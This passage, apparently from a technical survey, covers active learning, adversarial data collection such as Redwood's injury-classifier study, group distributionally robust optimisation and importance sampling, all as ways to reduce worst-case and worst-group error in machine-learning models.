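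The saving disappears if the label is 1 only on a small interval somewhere and 0 everywhere else. If the inputs are divided into 1,000 slots of equal probability and the label is 1 in just one of them, a label of 0 rules out only one slot. Whatever score the builder uses, they need about 500 labels for an even chance of finding the right slot. Dasgupta proves that some targets of this kind need at least on the order of 1/ε labels, so active learning has no real advantage over random labelling for them.

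Once a labeled example falls inside the interval, the ends are easy to locate because each is a threshold. If the interval covers a tenth of the inputs, it takes about ten random labels to find it and roughly 15 more to locate both ends closely enough for an error rate of 0.001.

Rare failures are like the small interval in that almost all the labels go to finding the first one. If the failure region has a probability of one in a million, an even chance of hitting it takes about half a million labels, and finding its edges afterwards takes only a handful.

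Labeling related inputs can sometimes help locate the region. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the true boundary cuts off only a sliver of the common inputs but divides a much rarer kind of input in half. Binary search on the rarer kind locates the boundary, and therefore the sliver, with about log(1/ε) labels. The pool must be large enough to contain the rarer kind, so it may have to be enormous. A builder who can write such inputs doesn't need so large a pool.

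People can also search for a failure directly. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech filter in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016). A random batch of text probably contains no hate speech, but a simple web search quickly finds some. In their model, the searcher returns an example that every classifier still under consideration gets wrong, or reports that no such example exists. If the label is 1 on k separate intervals, their algorithm needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, and the number of ordinary labels it needs is polynomial in k and log(1/ε).

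Those guarantees assume that the searcher is always right to report that no counterexample exists. A person who tests arbitrary software or a language model and finds no counterexample may have missed one.

### Scores that never use the labels

Some popular scores do not respond to the labels at all. A Gaussian process is a model that treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with a covariance k(x, x′) that is usually higher for inputs closer together. After n labels with noise variance σ², its remaining uncertainty about the function at x is

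$$\text{Var}_n(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^\top\,(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_n(x),$$

where k_n(x) holds the covariances between x and the labelled inputs, and K_n holds those among the labelled inputs. No label appears in the formula. If the builder fixes the covariance function and noise level beforehand and always labels the input with the greatest variance, the whole sequence of inputs is settled before the first label arrives.

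For instance, suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the labels are exact, and the covariance is e^(−|x−x′|). If the first input is 0, the variance at x is 1 − e^(−2x), which is greatest at 1, so 1 is the next input. The variance is then greatest at ½, and after that at ¼ and ¾. The choices are the same for a function that is zero at all five inputs and for one that jumps from 0 to 100 between two of them.

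*Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) similarly describes methods that use Gaussian models on a graph of similar inputs as "label ambivalent", because they mainly spread the labelled inputs evenly, much as farthest point sampling does. Sequential versions of G-optimal design, such as the one in *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025), also choose the next input using a variance that depends only on the inputs.

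Spreading inputs out may be what a builder concerned with worst-case error wants, but it doesn't require working in rounds. The builder can list all the inputs first, have them labelled together, and train the model once.

Labels affect later choices if the builder uses them to re-estimate the model's settings. For example, if early labels show that the function changes faster than expected, the builder shortens the correlation distance, which changes where later examples are chosen. In *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026), which selects examples to show a language model, labels affect the choices only through the re-estimated covariance settings and noise levels. The paper therefore calls its procedure a sequential experimental design rather than a label-adaptive learner. Krause and Guestrin's *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* analyses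 when it is significantly better to choose locations in response to earlier measurements than to fix them in advance.

### Sampling bias and confident errors

Scores that do respond to the model can still keep the loop from sampling the inputs where the model makes its worst mistakes. Dasgupta's survey gives an example with four groups of inputs along a line.

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | Right label |
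|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0 |
| B | 5% | 1 |
| C | 5% | 0 in the left half, 1 in the right half |
| D | 45% | 1 |

The model is a single threshold, so it cannot fit all four groups. The best threshold lies between A and B and has an error rate of 2.5%. But a small initial sample will probably come entirely from A and D, and the threshold fitted to it falls in C. The loop then labels the input closest to the threshold, which is also in C, as is every input it labels after that. The threshold settles in the middle of C, with an error rate of 5%, and more labels will not move it to the better position.

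The model is wrong on every input in B, and its confidence is high there because those inputs lie well to the left of the threshold. A builder who notices the higher error rate may still find 5% tolerable. A random initial sample of 10 inputs has a 60% chance of containing nothing from B. If B held one input in a thousand, even an initial sample of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time.

An uncertainty score can miss errors even when the initial sample is good, because it comes from the same model whose errors the builder wants to find. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong answer, that input ranks near the bottom of the list of inputs to label. The expected-change score fails in the same way. A label that contradicted the model would produce a gradient of length 0.99‖φ(x)‖, close to the largest possible, but the score gives that outcome a weight of only 0.01.

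Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 50 such confident errors, and at least 500 other inputs have less confident predictions. Labelling the 500 least confident inputs would find none of the errors, while labelling 500 random inputs would find two or three on average. This is a reason to include some random inputs in every round. Labelling about 300 random inputs gives a 95% chance of including at least one from a region that holds 1% of the pool. For a region with a probability of one in a million, the same chance requires about three million labels, so random sampling protects only against fairly common failures.

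Disagreement offers a provable remedy in simple cases. A method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which Dasgupta reviews, keeps track of every classifier in the class that fits all the labels so far, and asks for a label whenever two of them disagree about an input. After an initial sample from A and D, thresholds anywhere between those groups still fit, so the method would ask about inputs in B. (The original method assumes that some classifier in the class fits every label, but later versions drop this assumption.)

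When a perfect classifier exists, the number of labels is roughly θ·d·log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The disagreement coefficient θ is

$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{P(\text{some classifier within } r \text{ of the best one disagrees with it at } x)}{r},$$

where two classifiers are within r of each other if they differ on at most a share r of inputs. For thresholds, θ is at most 2, because thresholds within r of the right one can only dispute inputs up to r away on each side. For small intervals, θ is of order 1/ε. A tiny interval placed anywhere is close to a classifier that outputs 0 everywhere, so together such intervals dispute the whole domain. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a single known example inside the interval brings θ down to at most 4.

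For almost any new input, a large neural network has weight settings that fit all the earlier labels but give different answers. Active learning based on disagreement between such settings would therefore need nearly every label. In practice, builders compare a handful of trained models instead. Models with the same architecture and training data can easily share a confident error, which makes the disagreement score low where it should be high.

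### Small and large budgets

Hacohen and colleagues argue that small and large budgets need opposite strategies. Their theory considers two regions that the model learns separately, one of which needs fewer examples. In a version of their example scaled to larger label counts, the easy region holds 80% of inputs and has an error of e^(−m₁/100) after m₁ labels, while the hard region has an error of e^(−m₂/1,000) after m₂ labels. The average error is

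$$0.8\,e^{-m_1/100}+0.2\,e^{-m_2/1000}.$$

The builder minimises the worst-case error by putting the first 369 labels in the easy region and then ten of every eleven in the hard region. Random selection always puts 80% of the labels in the easy region. The best allocation puts a larger share there if the total is below about 473 labels, and a smaller share if the total is higher.

This advice concerns average error. To minimise the error of the worse region, the builder should put ten of every eleven labels in the hard region from the start. With 369 labels, the plan that minimises average error brings it to 0.22, but the hard region's error is still 1, the same as with no data. The other plan has an error of about 0.72 in both regions. So a builder with a small budget may have to choose between a model that works for most inputs and one that is mediocre everywhere.

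For small budgets, the researchers propose TypiClust, which embeds the images with a network trained without labels, groups them into clusters, and labels the most typical image in each of the largest clusters that have no labelled image yet. They compared it with random selection and seven other strategies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, mostly adding one to ten labels per class in each round. TypiClust clearly did best, and every other strategy, including the uncertainty scores, BADGE and Sener and Savarese's coverage method, did about as well as random selection or worse. With a training method that also uses unlabelled images, ten labels chosen by TypiClust gave 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. TypiClust fell behind when the budget was large.

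A model trained on very few labels might be bad at estimating its own uncertainty. To test this, the researchers trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose the uncertain images. With few labels, the results were even worse than with the ordinary uncertainty scores. Uncertain images are therefore a poor choice when there are few labels, even if the uncertainty estimates are good.

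All these results are for average accuracy. TypiClust is designed to select images from dense parts of the pool, so it passes over the isolated inputs that farthest point sampling picks first. The budget that counts as small also depends on the task, so *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes testing a low-budget and a high-budget strategy against random selection before committing to either.

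### Results for language-model fine-tuning

Active selection has had mixed results for language models in recent comparisons. Pandia and colleagues found that their difficulty-based methods often did worse than random selection, and that the best of their five difficulty scores depended on the dataset. Selecting examples on which the model's confidence varied most during training worked best on one dataset, and selecting those with the most variable gradients worked best on the other two. A builder would therefore have to know which score suited their data before choosing one. Several of the scores also require training a model on the full labelled dataset first, so they do not save any labelling.

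*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in preference training, where a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and the model learns to favour the better one. The active method kept the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and other AI models as judges. Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that random pairs are good enough because the model's own current answers already provide informative pairs.

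Active selection did prevent some failed training runs. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because a few runs collapsed. Under active selection, the scores hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the two other models in that comparison. These results are about the worst training runs, and the experiments did not measure errors on the worst prompts. The experiments also showed that a judge's scores can be misleading, since some models trained with a weak judge won over 90% of its comparisons while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

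*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) studies a large teacher model that generates training examples for a smaller student, guided by the student's current state. Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best active methods. The saving is worthwhile if running the teacher takes far more compute than scoring examples with the student, which the paper considers a reasonable assumption because the teacher may be a thousand times larger.

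In a small experiment, a selection strategy may beat a random subset only by luck, so a builder should compare it with several random subsets. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 different subsets of 500 examples, and the test scores varied considerably. A single example can also cause errors in other translations. After fine-tuning on an example that contained the word "panalangin", models wrongly used that word elsewhere.

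### Adversarial data collection

In adversarial data collection, people or programs look for inputs on which the current model fails, and the builder adds them to the training set with the right labels. This is a form of active learning that relies on the searchers to recognise failures, even when the model is confident, rather than ranking a pool of inputs by the model's own uncertainty. The searchers don't have to wait for a rare region to appear in a random sample, which is the main difficulty in the interval example.

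Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation that injured a character. They began with 166,210 labelled story excerpts, of which 10% were injurious, and then collected failures in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier missed.
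- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased examples from the previous round, which added 12,514.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 with the help of an editing tool.

People labelled all the new examples. About half of the handwritten ones and 62% of the tool-assisted ones were injurious. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary example for each new one, so the training set stayed the same size. About 11% of the final set came from the three rounds.

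| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious continuations missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations blocked in the same test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training made failures about twice as hard to find but did not remove them, and the classifier got no worse on ordinary stories. Contractors working by hand for 1,000 hours would find about 1,360 failures instead of 3,000. The worst case in the strict sense, the largest error on any input, was as bad as before.

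The ordinary test was too small to show whether rare failures became less common. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious excerpts, a rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Finding those 2,447 had already required checking 100,033 excerpts, because only 2.4% were injurious. Ziegler and colleagues also attribute much of the reliability to a strict threshold. The classifier blocked a continuation if it estimated the probability of injury at above roughly 0.2%, and human raters found the remaining stories about as good as unfiltered ones. However, this threshold also blocked a quarter of harmless outputs, which would be unacceptable for many tasks.

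The collected examples were themselves biased toward borderline cases. Contractors could submit any injurious example that the classifier scored as safe, so they had no reason to look for severe injuries. Researchers on the team, who searched differently, still found failures with direct and serious injuries. The team later found that the classifier had barely learned from the new examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed as safe more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held out for validation. The improvement in the table therefore depended on small changes in score near a very strict threshold. A larger model might have gained more from the same data.

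A builder who repeats the exercise can pay more for severe failures than for borderline ones. Retraining after each small batch should also help, because someone who has found one kind of failure can keep submitting variations of it until the model changes. The Redwood team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples.

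## Dividing a data budget among groups to lower the worst group's error

A builder who can name the groups that matter needs far less data to bound the worst group's average error than to bound the error on every input. Suppose there are 100 groups, and the builder wants to measure a model's error rate on each to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for all 100 together. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, about 1,660 random examples from each group are enough, or 166,000 in total. This number does not depend on how many coordinates each input has. The examples can still miss a narrow spike in the error, but a spike that affects so few inputs barely changes the group's average.

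### The minimax objective and its weight update

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst-performing group. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the worst group.

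The second form leads to a training method that alternates between the weights and the model. Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights and raise the weight of a group according to its loss:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

The step size η controls how quickly the weights move. After each update, the model trains with the new weights, either by drawing more examples from the heavily weighted groups or by multiplying their losses. (Importance sampling would correct for the oversampling, but here the changed mixture is the point.)

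Here are three updates with η = 1 for groups A, B and C. The losses are invented to show how a model might respond as its training shifts towards C.

| Update | Measured losses (A, B, C) | New weights (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.18, 0.24, 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.18, 0.22, 0.60 |

The first update multiplies C's weight by e^1.0, or about 2.7, and A's by only e^0.2, or about 1.2, before rescaling. By the third update, A and C have the same loss, so the ratio between their weights stops changing. The worst group's loss has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5, but A's loss has risen. If A makes up 80% of ordinary inputs, B 15% and C 5%, the average loss has risen from 0.27 to about 0.49.

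For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the method converges, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. They also prove that the minimax model minimises the average loss on some fixed mixture of the groups. Someone who knew that mixture could collect data in those proportions and train as usual. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such a mixture may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, one model keeps the loss on both to 0.6 or less, but training on any fixed weighting of the two produces a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

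### How many examples the groups need together

Research on multi-distribution learning covers on-demand sampling, where the builder can request new examples from any of k groups during training. The aim is a model whose error on every group is at most ε above the lowest worst-group error that any model in the class can achieve. The number of examples needed depends on k, ε, and the VC dimension d, which measures the class's flexibility.

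If some model in the class is perfect on every group, the orders of magnitude for d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01 are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| When the builder decides the allocation | Order | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | dk/ε | 10,000,000 |
| In three rounds | d√k/ε | 1,000,000 |
| In about log k rounds | (d + k)/ε | 110,000 |

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) proved the three-round result in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. They also showed that about log k rounds are necessary and sufficient to reach the lowest total amount of data. For k = 100 groups, the natural logarithm is 4.6, so a few rounds achieve nearly all of the saving. This matters in practice because each round requires waiting for new data and training again.

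Their proof of the lower limit uses an example that shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that one of the 100 groups takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each. The builder does not know which is which, and data from one group says nothing about the others. Someone who has to allocate everything in advance must collect 1,000 examples from each group, or 100,000. With three rounds, the builder can:

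- take 10 from every group, which settles the 89 easy ones, for 1,000 examples;
- take 100 from each of the remaining 11, for 1,100;
- take 1,000 from the last group.

That comes to 3,100 examples. With two rounds, the builder has to skip a step, and the plan that needs the fewest examples takes 100 from every group and then 1,000 from the hard group, for a total of 11,000.

Choosing training points adaptively did little to reduce the worst error over all inputs, because the labels didn't show where a spike was. But a modest random sample from a group is enough to show that its average error is high.

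The algorithm is similar to group DRO. In each round it fits a model to the current mixture and tests the model on a sample from every group. It then raises the weights of the groups whose error is above a threshold and lowers the weights of the rest. The final prediction is a majority vote of the models from all the rounds, so the guarantee does not apply to the last model alone.

When no model is perfect, the number of examples needed rises to the order of (d + k)/ε², or 11 million in the same case, compared with a billion for an allocation fixed in advance. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reached this order independently, though Peng's bound has a slightly larger extra factor. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of log(k)/ε² rounds, about 46,000 here. Haghtalab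 and colleagues reduced this to about √k rounds, or ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The efficient method returns a random choice among several models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to deploy a single network. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the builder must use one fixed model from the class, some problems still take on the order of dk/ε² examples. The formulas also don't give a useful data budget for a language model, because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. But the builder still has a reason to collect data in rounds, which is to find out which groups are hard before collecting most of the data.

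### Groups that cannot improve

Both group DRO and the guarantees above measure success by the worst group's error, which may be impossible to reduce. If annotators disagree so much on the labels for one group that no model can get below 30% error there, a model with 30% error on every group is already optimal by this measure.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two groups. Group A is so noisy that no model can reduce its loss below 0.90, which the current model has already reached. Group B has a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.20. Group DRO shifts weight to A, even though more training on A cannot lower its loss. With η = 1 and unchanged losses, ten updates make A's weight about 20 times B's. Improving B does not improve the objective, because the maximum loss stays at 0.90 whether B's loss is 0.20 or 0.89.

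The remedy is to compare groups by excess loss, which is the model's loss on a group minus the lowest loss achievable on it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\big).$$

A's excess loss is 0 and B's is 0.40, so the weight now moves to B. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, note that the subtraction has no effect on ordinary average-loss training, because it only shifts the total by a constant. It does affect training when the weights depend on which group is worst.

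L*_g is unknown, so the builder has to estimate it. Sima and colleagues train a reference model on an equal mixture of the groups and use its loss as the estimate. In their example, the reference reaches a loss of 0.50 on B, so B's estimated excess starts at 0.10. Once the model's loss on B falls below 0.50, the estimated excess turns negative and weight shifts back to A, even though B could still improve a great deal. A poor reference therefore limits how much the method can help.

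Konti and colleagues instead train a separate model for each group of patients who have had the same medical tests, and measure each model's loss by cross-validation. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, which is larger for small groups, because an estimate that is too high would hide a group's room for improvement. But a small group may not have enough data to train a good model alone, even if a model shared with other groups could do well on it.

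Sima and colleagues tested the reference model on robot-control data, using 9,500 recorded episodes in seven groups, such as door opening and table wiping. They learned the group weights with a small model before training a larger one, and added a term that stops the weights from concentrating on a few groups.

| How they set the group weights | Average success | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68.4% | 51.4% |
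| Raw loss, with the anti-collapse term | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| Excess loss, without the anti-collapse term | 73.8% | 48.7% |
| Excess loss, with the anti-collapse term | 76.2% | 68.5% |

Weighting groups by excess loss alone did worse on the worst group than weighting them equally. The large gain came only when the builder measured the right quantity and kept some weight on every group.

### Results for language models

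Group DRO was first used in language-model training mainly to choose pretraining data. As Sima and colleagues describe it, DoReMi (2023) used group DRO to train a small model on its excess loss relative to a reference model trained on an equal mixture. It then used the resulting group weights as fixed data proportions for a much larger model, to speed up pretraining.

More recent methods adjust the mixture during training, because the worst group keeps changing. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, found that the worst data source changed about 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in preference training and 20 times in reinforcement learning. Their method keeps a running average of each source's loss, weighted toward recent batches, and adds a bonus that grows while the source goes unsampled. It draws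 the next batch from the source with the highest total. This takes almost no extra time because training already computes the losses it uses.

They compared it with sampling all sources equally. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with equal sampling first.

| Training and model | Groups | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, general instructions | 27.2 → 28.5 | 39.4 → 37.9 |
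| Supervised, Llama3.1-8B | Same | 22.1 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 25.3 |
| Preference, Qwen2.5-3B | Code, multilingual, science | 76.8 → 79.3 | 80.5 → 81.6 |
| Preference, Llama3.2-3B | Same | 73.8 → 77.4 | 81.1 → 81.9 |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Three kinds of puzzle | 18.9 → 21.8 | 29.0 → 28.7 |
| Reinforcement, GLM4-9B | Four kinds of common-sense question | 77.9 → 84.9 | 84.1 → 87.7 |

The worst group improved in all six settings, by between 1.4 and 7.0 points, while the average fell in three. Some of the gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Across three runs of the Qwen2.5-3B setting, the worst group gained 2.6 points, give or take 1.0. A more compute-intensive excess-loss method, which first trains a specialist model for every source, did about one point better on the worst group in that setting and about the same with Llama3.2-3B. Zang and colleagues' guarantee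 assumes convex losses, so it does not cover these models.

Noisy measurements can also make it hard to tell which group is worst. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student to imitate three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. With plain group DRO, the apparent worst group changed 52 times in 145 steps. In more than half of the steps without sudden spikes, the gap between the worst group and the next worst was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

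A brief spike in the measured loss on code raised that group's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst group by then. The updates repeatedly multiply the weights, which makes each one proportional to e raised to η times the sum of the group's past losses, so one false reading stays in the sum permanently.

Chen and colleagues limited how far a single reading could shift the weights, moved the weights only slightly when differences were within the noise, and defined the worst group as the one that had fallen furthest from its own best level. The table compares these three changes with other ways to set the mixture, using the average score on two benchmarks per group over three runs.

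| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| Plain group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| Favouring groups that are improving fast | 24.8 | 22.6 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
| Modified group DRO | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 | 32.9 |

Even the plain version beat the fixed mixture in every group. The modified version improved mathematics most and made little difference to instruction following. The scores come from the checkpoint with the highest mean benchmark score in each run, which probably inflates the results of all the methods that train the student this way.

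A third approach forms groups from the model's performance. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often each model had recently solved them, and regrouped them as it improved.

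One method gave more weight to groups with high loss, and the other gave those groups more attempts per problem while keeping the overall mean at four. Training noise is lowest when the number of attempts is proportional to the square root of a group's variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many attempts. Both methods raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points compared with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that treats all problems alike.

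Those results are benchmark averages. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small study on the MATH benchmark, where it was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for an ordinary form of group DRO and 39.6% for their method. When problems are grouped by difficulty, a problem leaves the hardest group as soon as the model learns to solve it, so high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on any particular subject or for any particular kind of user.

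### Networks that fit every training group

Group DRO works by changing the weights on each group's training loss, so it has little effect once a network fits all its training examples and every group's loss is near zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped much more when they stopped training early, before the network had memorised the data. The table gives accuracy on the worst test group.

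| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A network that can't fit every training example will get some wrong. Under ordinary training those errors fall on the rare group, so stopping early makes that group's accuracy worse on two of the datasets. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly. With early stopping, its average accuracy was between one and four points below that of ordinary full training. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

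The problem is less severe when a model sees each example only once, which Zang and colleagues say is typical of language-model post-training, but it returns when someone trains repeatedly on a small dataset.

### Small groups and wrong group labels

A model can have a low training loss on a tiny group and still do badly on new inputs from that group. In one Waterbirds run, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,498. Together with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered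 average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Small test samples also make it hard to tell which group is worst. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of 100 groups and is tested on 56 examples from each. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 79%. Extra training data for that group would be wasted, so it makes sense to test the group on a second sample before acting on the result.

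Mistakes in the group labels can hide a group on which the model does poorly. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images of waterbirds against land, and another group has 1,057 images of waterbirds against water. If annotators recorded 3% of those water backgrounds as land, about 32 easy images would join the 56 hard ones. A model that is right on 60% of the hard images and 99% of the easy ones would then appear about 74% accurate on the group. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO still kept a high worst-group accuracy in additional experiments with imperfectly specified groups, so moderate labeling errors need not ruin the method.

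Wrong training labels keep a group's loss high, so group DRO trains harder on the mistakes. Using excess loss, which subtracts an estimate of the achievable loss, reduces this effect if the estimate reflects the label noise.

### Equal numbers from each group

A builder may get most of the benefit just by balancing the groups. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared group DRO with several simpler methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

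| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Draw each class equally often | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Draw each group equally often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Cut every group to the size of the smallest | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

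Cutting the groups to equal size discarded most of the data. On Waterbirds it left 224 of 4,795 images, yet it had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. It was also about seven times faster than group DRO. Group DRO had a higher mean worst-group accuracy across the four datasets only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, cutting the groups to equal size did slightly better, averaging 82.2% compared with 81.3%. The networks had already learned general features from other data, which may be why so few examples were enough.

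Drawing each group equally often fails when the groups differ in difficulty as well as size. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that this gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training, because the network learned the smallest group very well at the expense of the others. Group DRO weights groups by loss instead of size, so it can give a small, easy group a small share.

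Careful tuning also accounts for much of the improvement. Ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA here, but only 47.8% in the narrower search by Sagawa and colleagues. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A builder who can't afford group labels for the whole training set should therefore label the validation set first. Balancing the groups and measuring accuracy on each is a sensible start, and group DRO is worth trying if some groups still do worse than others.

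### Groups nobody named and errors inside a group

Group DRO does not protect groups that nobody has identified. One alternative, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, treats the examples that model misclassifies as likely members of neglected groups, and repeats those examples when training a second model. In a comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, its mean worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, barely above the 73.5% for ordinary training and below the 76.2% for balancing the classes. The researchers still needed a validation set with group labels to choose the settings.

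Treating every combination of attributes as a separate group soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and measuring the error on each to within 0.05 takes about 1.7 million examples, at 1,660 per group. Thirty attributes define about a billion groups, most of which would be empty in almost any dataset.

Errors can also be concentrated inside a group with a good average. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate on every group, but in one group all the errors come from a single kind of input that the model always gets wrong. If the builder uses error rates as the losses, the groups' weights stay equal. If the builder makes that kind of input a separate group, its measured loss is 1, and with η = 1 each update multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. Averages can hide errors in the same way in safety data grouped by category of harm, if one way of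 phrasing a request always gets a harmful response.

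## Importance sampling in training and in measuring rare failures

Importance sampling draws a rare kind of input more often than it occurs, then multiplies each example by a weight that corrects for the oversampling. This can make an estimate less noisy, and it is most useful for measuring failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. In training, however, the weights cancel the extra emphasis on rare inputs that a builder concerned with worst-case error usually wants. Oversampling without the weights keeps that emphasis and can change what the model learns.

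### The identity and the best sampling density

Let p be the density of inputs in ordinary use, q the density from which the builder samples, and ℓ(x) the loss at x. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]=\int p(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx=\int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right].$$

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. An input that the builder samples ten times too often counts for a tenth. The identity holds for any q that is positive wherever p(x)ℓ(x) is not zero, so the choice of q affects only the noise. With n independent samples, the variance of the estimate is

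$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\int\frac{p(x)^2\,\ell(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx-\mu^2\right),\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}_p[\ell].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at least (∫ p|ℓ| dx)², and it equals this bound when q is proportional to p|ℓ|. If the loss is never negative, every weighted loss then equals μ, so the variance is zero. Nobody can use this density exactly, because computing it requires knowing the loss everywhere, but a rough guess can achieve most of the reduction in variance.

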